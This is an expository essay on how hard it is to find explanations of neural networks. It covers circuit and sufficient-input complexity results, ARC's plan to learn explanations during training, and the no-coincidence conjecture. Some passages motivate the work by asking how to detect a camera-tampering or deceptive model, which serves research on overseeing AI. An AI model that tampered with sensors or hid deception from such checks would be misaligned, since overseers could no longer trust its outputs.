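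Someone might instead want a set of inputs that determines the output in every case, so that nobody has to collect the others. If all combinations of input values can occur, there is only one smallest set. Suppose the inputs in I are enough to determine the output, and so are those in J. Take two cases s and s′ that agree on the inputs I and J share, and build a third case t with the values of s on I and those of s′ everywhere else. Then t agrees with s on I and with s′ on J, so all three cases have the same output. The shared inputs are therefore enough to determine the output. Repeating the argument shows that the smallest set contains exactly the inputs that can make a difference in some case.

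So nobody has to choose between candidate sets, but each input still needs a test. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that testing a single input is already coNP-complete when the model is given as a compact circuit. In the bank's model, the last answer matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 6, as 5 and 1 do. With many large weights, checking this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

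In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared finding a smallest set for the whole model with finding a smallest reason for one decision. They found that the set is harder to find for linear models such as perceptrons, while the reason is harder for neural networks and decision trees.

The argument for a unique smallest set fails if some combinations never occur, because t may be one of them. There can then be several small sets with nothing in common, and Simas shows that finding one within a given budget is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Which inputs count as possible also matters in practice. Simas examined a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed to do so on all 4.3 billion combinations. For each of the four extra blocks, a pair of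 inputs shows that it is needed. Simas could establish the result for all combinations only because the classifier has the structure of a decision tree, whose leaves can be compared without running every input.

### Finding a small circuit

Adolfi and colleagues ask the corresponding questions about a network's internal units. They define a circuit as a subset of the units and the connections between them, run with everything else deleted. Given a multilayer perceptron, one input x and a number u, the bounded local sufficient-circuit problem is to find a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output on x as the whole network, or to report that there is none. Running a proposed circuit on x is enough to check it, so the yes-or-no version is in NP.

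The proof that it is NP-hard starts from graphs. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices is a standard NP-complete problem. Take a graph with vertices A to E and the six edges AB, AC, BC, CD, DE and EA, and ask whether it has a clique of three. Adolfi and colleagues turn such a question into a network with four layers:

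- one input unit, which receives the value 1;
- one unit per vertex, which copies the input;
- one unit per edge, which fires only if the units for both its endpoints fire;
- one output unit, which outputs 1 if at least three edge units fire.

This network has 13 units. On input 1 all six edge units fire, so it outputs 1. A circuit of at most 8 units that does the same must include the input and output units, which leaves room for six others. At least three of these must be edge units, so at most three can be vertex units. An edge unit fires only if both its endpoints are in the circuit, and three vertices have at most three edges between them. The circuit must therefore consist of three vertices that are all joined to each other, plus their edges. Only A, B and C meet this condition.

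For general k, the budget is k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 units, and a circuit that small exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices. Since building the network takes little time, a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find cliques. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and k = 20, the circuit has only 212 units, but there are about 3.4 × 10^41 sets of 20 vertices.

The global problem is to find a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof starts from a problem about formulas that join terms with "or" and are true whatever values the variables take. That problem is to decide whether k of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. In "x, or not x, or y", the first two terms are enough.

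The network for such a formula has two units per term. If a circuit leaves out any unit that represents a variable, an extra unit blocks the output on some input, so a circuit can save units only by dropping terms. Confirming that a smaller circuit works means showing that the shorter formula is never false, which is hard in itself.

The global question is harder than the local one for circuits, but Bassan, Amir and Katz found the reverse for the input features of a neural network. The results differ because a sufficient reason for one decision, which is a local explanation, already has to hold under every change to the other features, while a local circuit only has to match the model on the inputs someone has run.

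### Small circuits and approximate answers

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the object to be found is small. For instance, a vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Finding one with at most k vertices takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, so for k = 20 the extra factor is about a million, however large the graph is. Complexity theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. They doubt that clique is one of them, because k stays in the exponent of the graph's size in all known algorithms. They call this kind of hardness W[1]-hardness.

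The network built from a graph has four layers, weights of at most 1, one input and one output, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. A method that was fast whenever the network is shallow and the circuit small would therefore find small cliques quickly. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even with all of these quantities as parameters. Of their results, this comes closest to the general claim that a short explanation can still be hard to find. Tiny circuits are an exception in practice. A large computer could go through the roughly 8 × 10^12 subsets of five units in a network of 1,000, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets of ten.

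Depth makes some questions about a network harder to answer. Barceló and colleagues studied the problem of finding the smallest change to an input that flips the output. Under a conjecture about parameterised complexity classes, and with limits on the precision of the weights, they show that this problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. Shallow networks can be hard to explain too, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding smallest sufficient reasons is NP-hard with just one hidden layer.

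Perhaps a circuit slightly larger than the smallest would do. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always stay within a fixed number of units of the smallest sufficient circuit, or get within any percentage of it that the user chooses. This does not rule out a guarantee such as "at most twice the smallest", which would satisfy many users. (For sets of units that overlap with every sufficient circuit, they do rule out any constant factor.)

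They also exclude algorithms that err in only "a small number of cases". In that result, "small" means polynomially many of the exponentially many inputs of a given length, so an algorithm that fails on one network in a million could still exist. The result doesn't establish whether typical networks are hard.

The table gives some of their results. P means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Π₂ᵖ is Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

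| Task | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find at most u units whose activations, copied from one run into others, carry its output over | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find at most u units that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
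| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one unit whose removal breaks it | P | open |

Counting the small sufficient circuits is also hard, so nobody can easily estimate how likely a heuristic is to find one. Adolfi and colleagues point out a practical approach to the local problems that are NP-complete. Each can be efficiently translated into the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and programs often solve this for very large formulas even though the problem is hard in the worst case. No such efficient translation is known for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

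### A circuit in ten tests

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. Their algorithm puts the units in some order and considers the networks left after removing the first unit, the first two, and so on. The full network shows the behaviour and the empty one is assumed not to, so somewhere in the sequence a working network is followed directly by a broken one. Binary search finds such a place.

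In a network with 1,024 units, binary search can find a sufficient circuit in ten tests. Each test removes units in a fixed order and checks whether the network still works. If it works with the first 512 removed but fails with 768 removed, the next test removes 640, halfway between the two. Each test halves the gap between a working network and a broken one, so after ten tests the gap is a single unit. If the search ends with 725 removals working and 726 failing, the 299 remaining units are a sufficient circuit, and removing the 726th unit breaks it. A smallest circuit, by contrast, is one of 2^1024 subsets of the units, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

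The method needs only one transition from working to broken, so a broken network may start working again as more units are removed. It also needs the empty network, with every unit removed, to fail. If the behaviour is "outputs 0" and the empty network also outputs 0, the search has nothing to find. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explicitly assume that the empty network fails when they analyse related algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

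Ten tests give very little assurance about the size of the result. Suppose one unit produces the behavior by itself and the other 1,023 contribute nothing. If that unit comes last in the order, the search returns it alone. If it comes first, every test fails, and the search returns the entire network with that unit as the breaking point. Both answers are quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the order, which may help but adds no guarantee.

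Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, to distinguish stronger kinds of minimality. Its six units compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six units with ⊕. The repeated values cancel and the 0 has no effect, so the network outputs x₂.

All six units together form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing the first breaks it, even though the sixth is useless. The first three units form a locally minimal circuit because removing any one of them breaks it, although removing the second and third together does not. The second and fourth units form a subset-minimal circuit because together they compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone. The smallest circuit is the first unit alone.

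Finding a locally minimal circuit means going through the units repeatedly and removing each one that the circuit still works without. For 1,024 units, this takes at most about 525,000 tests, which is manageable if each test is a quick run of the network. But a user who sees that no single unit can be removed from the result may wrongly conclude that no smaller explanation exists.

### Why current methods return poor circuits

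Researchers have reported that automated methods often return circuits that fail on new inputs, contain superfluous units or vary a lot with the settings. Adolfi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of problem such methods can solve. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method that goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the network's behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can have many superfluous units and are not guaranteed to be faithful on inputs that weren't used in the search.

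This accounts for the pattern of failures, but some of them may simply come from testing circuits on too few inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues also acknowledge that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Their main example is redundancy. If many different circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. But that circuit is a less informative explanation, because the circuits the heuristic missed are competing accounts of how the network produces the behaviour.

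### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with two checks, one stricter than the other. The search goes through the units once and removes each one that the circuit can lose and still pass the check. The looser check requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the network's on sampled inputs. The stricter one requires a verifier to prove that the output stays within the tolerance for every input in a small region around the samples. To get this proof, they combined the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input and passed it to the verifier, which computes bounds on how far the two outputs can differ.

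They ran both versions on vision models from the benchmarks of a neural network verification competition, with 100 circuits per dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the circuits from sampling averaged 16.5 units, and 46.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The certified circuits averaged 19.2 units, and all of them stayed within the tolerance. On TaxiNet, the circuits from sampling averaged 5.8 units and the certified ones 6.8, but only 9.5% of the circuits from sampling stayed within the tolerance.

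On these networks, faithful circuits of almost the same size existed, and a simple search found them once the test was good enough. The unfaithfulness came from weak checking, not from the difficulty of the search. With the better check, however, a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

The guarantee also covers less than the global problem, since it holds only near the sampled inputs. In this experiment it depends on setting the deleted units to zero, so Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a whole range of values for those units. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits from ordinary methods passed this test, depending on the dataset and on whether the method had replaced deleted units with zeros or with average values.

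A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a working circuit never breaks it. The six-unit toy network violates this because its first unit works alone but not when the second is added. Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that are faithful across both a range of inputs and a range of values for the deleted units, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs is itself possible. Real networks are unlikely to meet the last condition exactly, because the activations in one layer largely determine those in the next.

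When monotonicity holds, Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest. Call a set of units a blocking set if the network fails without it. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set, and the smallest collection of units that does so is a smallest circuit. Finding such a collection is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets of up to three units, which gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the circuit from the single pass matched that bound, so no faithful circuit could be smaller.

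The components in these experiments were single neurons for MNIST and whole convolutional filters for the other datasets. The average size of the certified circuits ranged from about 5 to 66 components. With 1,024 components, there would be up to 179 million candidate blocking sets of three or fewer, and testing them all on one machine at one second per proof would take more than five years. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers now handle some models with a million parameters but still have major difficulties with transformers.

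### Explanations that are not subsets of units

The network built from the graph outputs 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 0, so "the output equals the input" describes its behaviour completely, and two runs are enough to confirm it. The task is NP-hard only because the explanation has to be a small set of the network's own units. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to find an explanation in a language that can describe the behaviour directly.

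Requiring an explanation to be a subset of the network's parts can also hide short explanations. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, each hidden unit copies a different input, and the output is 1 if more than half of the hidden units fire. Removing any hidden unit changes the output on some input, so the smallest global circuit is the entire network, even though the sentence "it outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1" is enough to explain it to a reader.

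This limits what Adolfi and colleagues can establish about explanation in general, but it doesn't show that the search is easy in a less restricted language. If any program can be an explanation, there are far more candidates than there are subsets of units. The nearest formal problem is MINKT, which is to decide whether a short program can produce a given string within a time limit. The evidence that MINKT is hard concerns arbitrary strings rather than the behaviour of trained networks.

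## The view that explanations can be learned alongside the model

The hardness results for circuits and sufficient reasons concern a finished network with no record of how it was built. Such a record can make an explanation much easier to find. If an engineer built the divisor network by choosing the primes 83 and 97 and multiplying them, anyone watching could have written down "it fires on 83 and 97 only" with no extra computation. Someone who later finds only 8051 in the weights has to factor it, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a number like RSA-260.

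ARC hopes to use a network's training history to explain its behaviour. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, conjectures that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. Nobody has proved this, but if he is right, developers could build up an explanation during training, and the extra computation would be at most a fixed multiple of what training already requires.

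### From a checker to a search

Christiano set out his argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Unlike most interpretability researchers, he allows an explanation to be as long as the model and doesn't require that anyone be able to read it. But it does have to be specific. Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. The reason could be that a person will stand in front of the camera, or that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. A good explanation has to distinguish these cases.

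The argument assumes a formal checker, a program that scores how well a proposed explanation accounts for a given behaviour of a given model. ARC does not have one yet. With a checker, finding an explanation would be a well-defined search for a high-scoring string. Training is also a search for a high-scoring string, the model's weights, so the two searches can be compared.

In the simplest case, a developer finds a model by exhaustive search, trying every setting of 20 bits, which is 1,048,576 candidates. If the behaviour has an explanation of 20 bits, trying every string of that length takes no more attempts than finding the model did. If the explanation has only 18 bits, there are 262,144 candidates, so checking each one could take four times as long as testing a model without making the whole search longer than the search for the model. Christiano gives GPT-3, an OpenAI language model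 with 175 billion parameters, as a plausible case. One might hope to explain why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related with an argument of at most 175 billion parameters.

Local search is closer to real training than exhaustive search, which could not find GPT-3. The developer starts with a poor model, tries small random changes, and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose this takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the developer has to get 10 bits right, which takes about 1,024 attempts. The whole run then gets 10,000 bits right in about a million attempts, whereas exhaustive search would need up to 2^10,000.

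A short explanation can be learned alongside the model only if, whenever 10 bits of the model change, changing about 10 bits of a good explanation of the old model can produce a good explanation of the new one. A single exception could break the bound. If one 10-bit change to the model required a 40-bit change to the explanation, finding that change would take about a trillion attempts, a million times as many as the entire training run.

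Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss and adjusts all the weights together. Because it doesn't try candidates at random, counting attempts gives no bound. Christiano thinks it "very plausible" that an argument for local search would extend to gradient descent, but he has no proof. The checker's score would have to improve gradually along a path to a good explanation, and such a path may not exist even when the explanation does. For instance, standard training failed to find the simpler network that Shaw and colleagues built by hand.

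### Gliders

Christiano himself rejects the premise that explanations are always shorter than models. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A table of these rules takes 18 bits, one for each combination of the cell's state and its number of live neighbours (0 to 8).

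Suppose someone runs Conway's Game of Life on a huge, randomly filled grid. They notice that activity at one spot is often followed 40 steps later by activity ten cells down and ten to the right. The rules describe only how a cell depends on its neighbours and include nothing about moving objects. The explanation is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

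Drawn as a 5 × 5 picture with an empty border, a glider takes 25 bits, so it is longer than the rule table. (This depends on the code. Christiano allows about 200 bits for the rules, which is more than a glider needs, and his example of a longer explanation is a regularity that depends on one particular pattern of 250 cells.)

Guessing the 18-bit rule table takes at most 262,144 attempts, while guessing the 5 × 5 picture of a glider can take 34 million. Finding the explanation can therefore take more computation than finding the model, but it needn't take more than running the model. A random 5 × 5 block matches the picture with probability 1 in 2^25, so a random grid needs about 34 million cells before we can expect it to contain a glider. Gliders also form later from other debris, which makes them easier to find. If they are common enough to cause a noticeable correlation, someone who examines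 random blocks, using as much computation as the simulation, should find one.

The pattern of 250 cells would turn up by chance about once in 2^250 blocks, so a random grid would need around 10^75 cells for it to matter. Neither finding the pattern nor running the simulation would be feasible on a grid that large. If someone had placed the pattern on the grid deliberately, the starting grid would be part of the model, and the explanation could copy the pattern from there.

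The divisor network's list of divisors is short but takes a lot of computation to find. In the Game of Life, a description of the glider is longer than the rules that produce it, but finding it takes no more computation than the simulation already uses. This is why Christiano's bound includes the computation used to run the model as well as the computation used to find it.

The glider is an easy example because a person who sees one cross the grid can tell what it does. Other structures may appear just as often and be much harder to recognise.

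### Repeating the training run

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* stated the conjecture in terms of pairs of algorithms. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the random choice of training data, and produces the weights θ. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces an explanation π. The conjecture is that every T has an E with

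Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

whose explanations are good enough for ARC's matching sampling principle. Roughly, this means that an estimator with access to π can predict a network's typical behaviour as accurately as someone who spends the same computation running the network on random inputs.

Access to the seed can make E's task much easier. If T multiplies two random primes, E can use the seed to generate the same primes instead of factoring the product. ARC's 2026 research update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a more general reason for watching training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond how its outputs depend on its inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless, but someone who had watched training from the beginning would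 know what had been scrambled.

If T instead picks a huge N without knowing its factors, E cannot list the divisors either, but the conjecture doesn't require it to. If N has hundreds of digits, the network will almost certainly never fire in a million random runs, and estimating that it "practically never" fires is at least as accurate as the result of those runs. ARC's standard is therefore weaker than the one that made the divisor network hard to explain.

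ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computation to find as the model took to train, which would double the total computation. But even if every training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, researchers still have to invent it, and they don't yet know what form the explanation π should take.

The 2026 update considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can reproduce it from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But that program has to repeat the whole training run, so it is poorly suited to answering questions quickly. The update suggests that π might be a series of programs, each longer and faster to run than the one before.

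### Telling two mechanisms apart

An explanation of the camera model is useful to ARC only if it distinguishes a real face from a picture of one. Christiano therefore also asks whether someone can efficiently tell which of two mechanisms produced a given output. He calls this the tractability of discrimination. If no efficient method exists, even perfect labels for every training example would not be enough to train a detector for tampering. When he set out the argument, he had neither a strong case that explanation or discrimination is tractable nor a convincing counterexample to either. He decided to work on discrimination first because he expected an argument for it would probably help with explanation too.

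His test case comes from prime numbers. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime then

a^n ≡ a (mod n) for every whole number a,

which means that a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Computers can check this quickly even for very large n, so it makes a cheap test for primes. In a lecture on primality, Sutherland gives the example of 91. Dividing 2^91 by 91 leaves 37 and not 2, so 91 is not prime. But 341 = 11 × 31 passes the test for a = 2, and only fails when a = 3. Some composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. Gordon College's *Primes — Probably* gives 561 as an example.

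The number 561 is not prime, but it passes the Fermat test because of a coincidence among its prime factors, which are 3, 11 and 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For these three primes, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which happen to divide 560. So a^560 also leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainder for each of the three primes, they also do for their product, 561.

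We can distinguish the two efficiently. If n is an odd prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. Divided by 561, 2^140 leaves remainder 67, and its square, 2^280, leaves remainder 1, because 67² = 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 must be composite. Tests that look for such square roots, using a few random bases in place of 2, detect any composite number with high probability.

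Christiano asked whether such a small change repairs the Fermat test only because of a peculiarity of number theory, or whether a similar repair is possible whenever a test has two clearly different ways of passing. He looked for a mechanical procedure that takes the Fermat test, an explanation of why it works, and a hint shorter than the test and explanation together, and produces a correct primality test.

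This would be a stronger result than showing that a good test exists. An efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart may exist even if no efficient procedure can find it from the model. Robert Carmichael published his examples in 1910, and the fast randomised tests that reliably detect them appeared only in the 1970s, though few people had much reason to look for such tests before computers.

A companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, gives some reasons to think that two different mechanisms could, in theory, be impossible to tell apart efficiently. It also lists four possible ways to deal with tampered sensors even if that happens. The post acknowledges that a contrived example might interest only theorists, but ARC takes such cases seriously because it wants methods that work in the worst case. The analogy between primes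 and cameras is also loose, because a Carmichael number passes the Fermat test by coincidence, while someone who tampers with a camera is trying to produce a convincing picture.

### What the explanation should cover

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. ARC nonetheless recommends his 2025 critique in its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His most important objection is that the search for an explanation has a limited budget, and ARC had no good way to decide how to use it.

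Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training text, which is a result of American history. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can take anything as given, it could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", and ARC would learn nothing about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi saw no plan for a scoring rule that treats these two assumptions differently.

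The search can also look for connections that the model never learned. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search rewarded for finding such connections could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which training never had to do. Explaining the model could then take any amount of computation, however little training took, and the search might run out before it reached the behaviour that matters. For the conjecture to hold, the scoring rule has to prevent this.

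ARC considered working backwards from catastrophic outputs. A second program would detect these outputs, and the explanation would only need to cover why that program so rarely raises an alarm. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no plan for tracing the alarm back to the relevant parts of the model.

He also raises a practical problem with learning an explanation during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text in general, then train it for particular tasks. The explanation would have to start with the first stage and be general enough to adapt to any task in the second. If a company were still building on a base model from 2024 whose training nobody had monitored, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch. With a complete record, someone could repeat the original run, but that would cost about as much as it did the first time.

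Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan about a 0% chance of working. As he understood it, people at ARC usually said 10% to 20%.

### The 2026 reply

In 2026 someone who had just come back to ARC answered these objections in a comment on Matolcsi's critique. The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, who announced his return as executive director that August in *Returning to ARC*.

In 2025, ARC had in mind an estimator G(X | π) that uses an explanation π to estimate a quantity X, such as how often a network gives a certain answer. The reply replaces this with a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a random network, π can be empty because there is no learned structure to describe. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters that helps with all typical questions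 about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

On this account, π describes all the structure that training has put into the network, so nobody has to choose which behaviour it should explain. The estimator works through the remaining unstructured detail as far as its budget m allows. In Matolcsi's example, π would presumably describe how the network stores and uses the two facts about apples and the Moon. It would not need to mention gravity, because the network never learned about it.

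A π with a trillion parameters has room for a complete copy of the network's weights, so it doesn't compress the network. But a copy would be useless because the estimator already has the weights. To be useful, π has to contain something that makes them easier to reason about. The prime factors of N do this for the divisor network, although together they are about as long as N.

ARC has also become stricter about what an explanation may take for granted. It once expected to accept some facts about computation as unexplained regularities, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" for a chess program. According to the reply, ARC now wants to calculate from the program and the rules how much less often the program wins without its queen, more accurately than it could by playing out games.

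An explanation may still assume facts about the outside world, but ARC prefers the simplest facts from which the model's performance can be derived. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so assuming it would add a lot of complexity to the explanation. This is close to the reasoning behind a two-part code, where a longer hypothesis is worth using only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than the length it adds.

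The reply answers Matolcsi's objection for purely computational tasks, if such a π exists and someone can find it. For models trained on real data, it grants that someone still has to decide which facts about the data to include. It proposes learning every fact needed to predict the model's loss, on the theory that these would include everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC has done little work on this part. The new plan also makes the search more demanding, since π now has to cover all of the learned structure. The reply acknowledges that this makes the programme look much more ambitious.

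### Less than even odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers it a "much riskier bet" that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and puts the chance at "less than 50-50". His evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise produce explanations of what it has found.

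This seems fairly weak evidence for the bound. Mathematicians tend to work on problems where they expect to make progress, and they have sometimes spent decades on a single explanation. The conjecture is about how the effort of explaining something grows compared with the effort of finding it, and a list of successes doesn't show how much effort either took.

ARC also has little direct evidence from trained networks. Its 2026 research update says that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure in a network and turning it into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on such cases would be a "huge red flag". In the discussion of his return, Christiano adds that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He says that doing so for AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone.

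Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

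## Whether every surprising behaviour has a short, checkable explanation

Christiano is far more confident that good explanations exist than that anyone can find them efficiently. The case for their existence comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, yet mathematicians expect it to be true. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explains this expectation with a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence, and nobody sees any sign of a reason for it.

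A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, so ARC expects to find a reason in the network's structure. Such a general belief is hard to argue about, so in 2023 ARC turned it into a precise conjecture, which Eric Neyman set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates, not the parts of neural networks that interpretability researchers call circuits.

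### The conjecture

A reversible circuit never sends two inputs to the same output, because each of its gates can be undone. Take reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

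- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires into random groups of three and applies to each group one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

For n = 10 the circuit has 30 input bits. If the last ten are zeros, the other twenty can be anything, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs. A circuit that behaves randomly maps each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does, and the circuit therefore has property P, is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. If a randomly drawn circuit has property P, luck is not a believable explanation. The real reason may be very simple. For example, a circuit that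 flips every bit has property P because it turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC's first version used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This version failed because deep random circuits of that kind mostly give the same output on every input, so a constant output needs no special explanation. A verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s. Sampling doesn't help with property P, because in a random circuit only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs breaks it.

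### Why 99% and not 100%

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, it could certify that logical formulas are unsatisfiable. For a formula with n variables, we can build a circuit whose input is three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The circuit leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if x makes the formula false. When z is all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros only if x satisfies the formula. So the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote on this construction mistakenly has "satisfiable".) For example, the formula with the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" is false for every assignment, so its six-bit circuit always turns a final 00 into 11.

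If a perfect verifier existed, its advice would serve as a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier exists, because a single bad input is enough to refute property P. ARC doesn't believe that NP and coNP are equal.

The conjecture requires less, because V may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, points out that 99% of random objects look random in many easily tested ways. For instance, a random circuit uses the different kinds of gate about equally often, so V could accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gates without checking anything else.

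V sometimes has to be this lenient. Suppose a circuit with n = 10 leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty with no discernible pattern. Only the 1,024 settings of the middle ten bits matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking property P, so about 37% of such circuits have the property by luck. Their only identifiable structure is the ten unchanged bits, so V has to accept them on that basis, and it will also accept the 63% that lack the property. This is acceptable because random circuits almost never leave ten bits unchanged.

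So π is closer to a heuristic argument than to a proof. A verifier of this kind would still be a significant discovery because it would give heuristic arguments a formal language, as proof checkers have done for proofs. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

### The advice still has to be found

If the conjecture is true, the advice π exists and V can check it quickly, but the conjecture sets no limit on the computation needed to find π. If π has 1,000 bits, trying every possibility could take 2^1000 runs of V.

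Cleverer searches may fail too. Suppose someone designs a circuit with an obvious reason for property P, then uses a random key to scramble it into an equivalent circuit C that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The original circuit, the reason and the key together are good advice for C, because V can repeat the scrambling, confirm that it produces C, and check the original. But 99% of random circuits have no acceptable advice, so an efficient search that found acceptable advice for scrambled circuits would distinguish them from random ones. If the scrambling works as assumed, an efficient search can therefore succeed on at most about 1% of scrambled circuits. Nobody has proved that such scrambling is possible, but it is compatible with the conjecture.

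### Attempts to settle it

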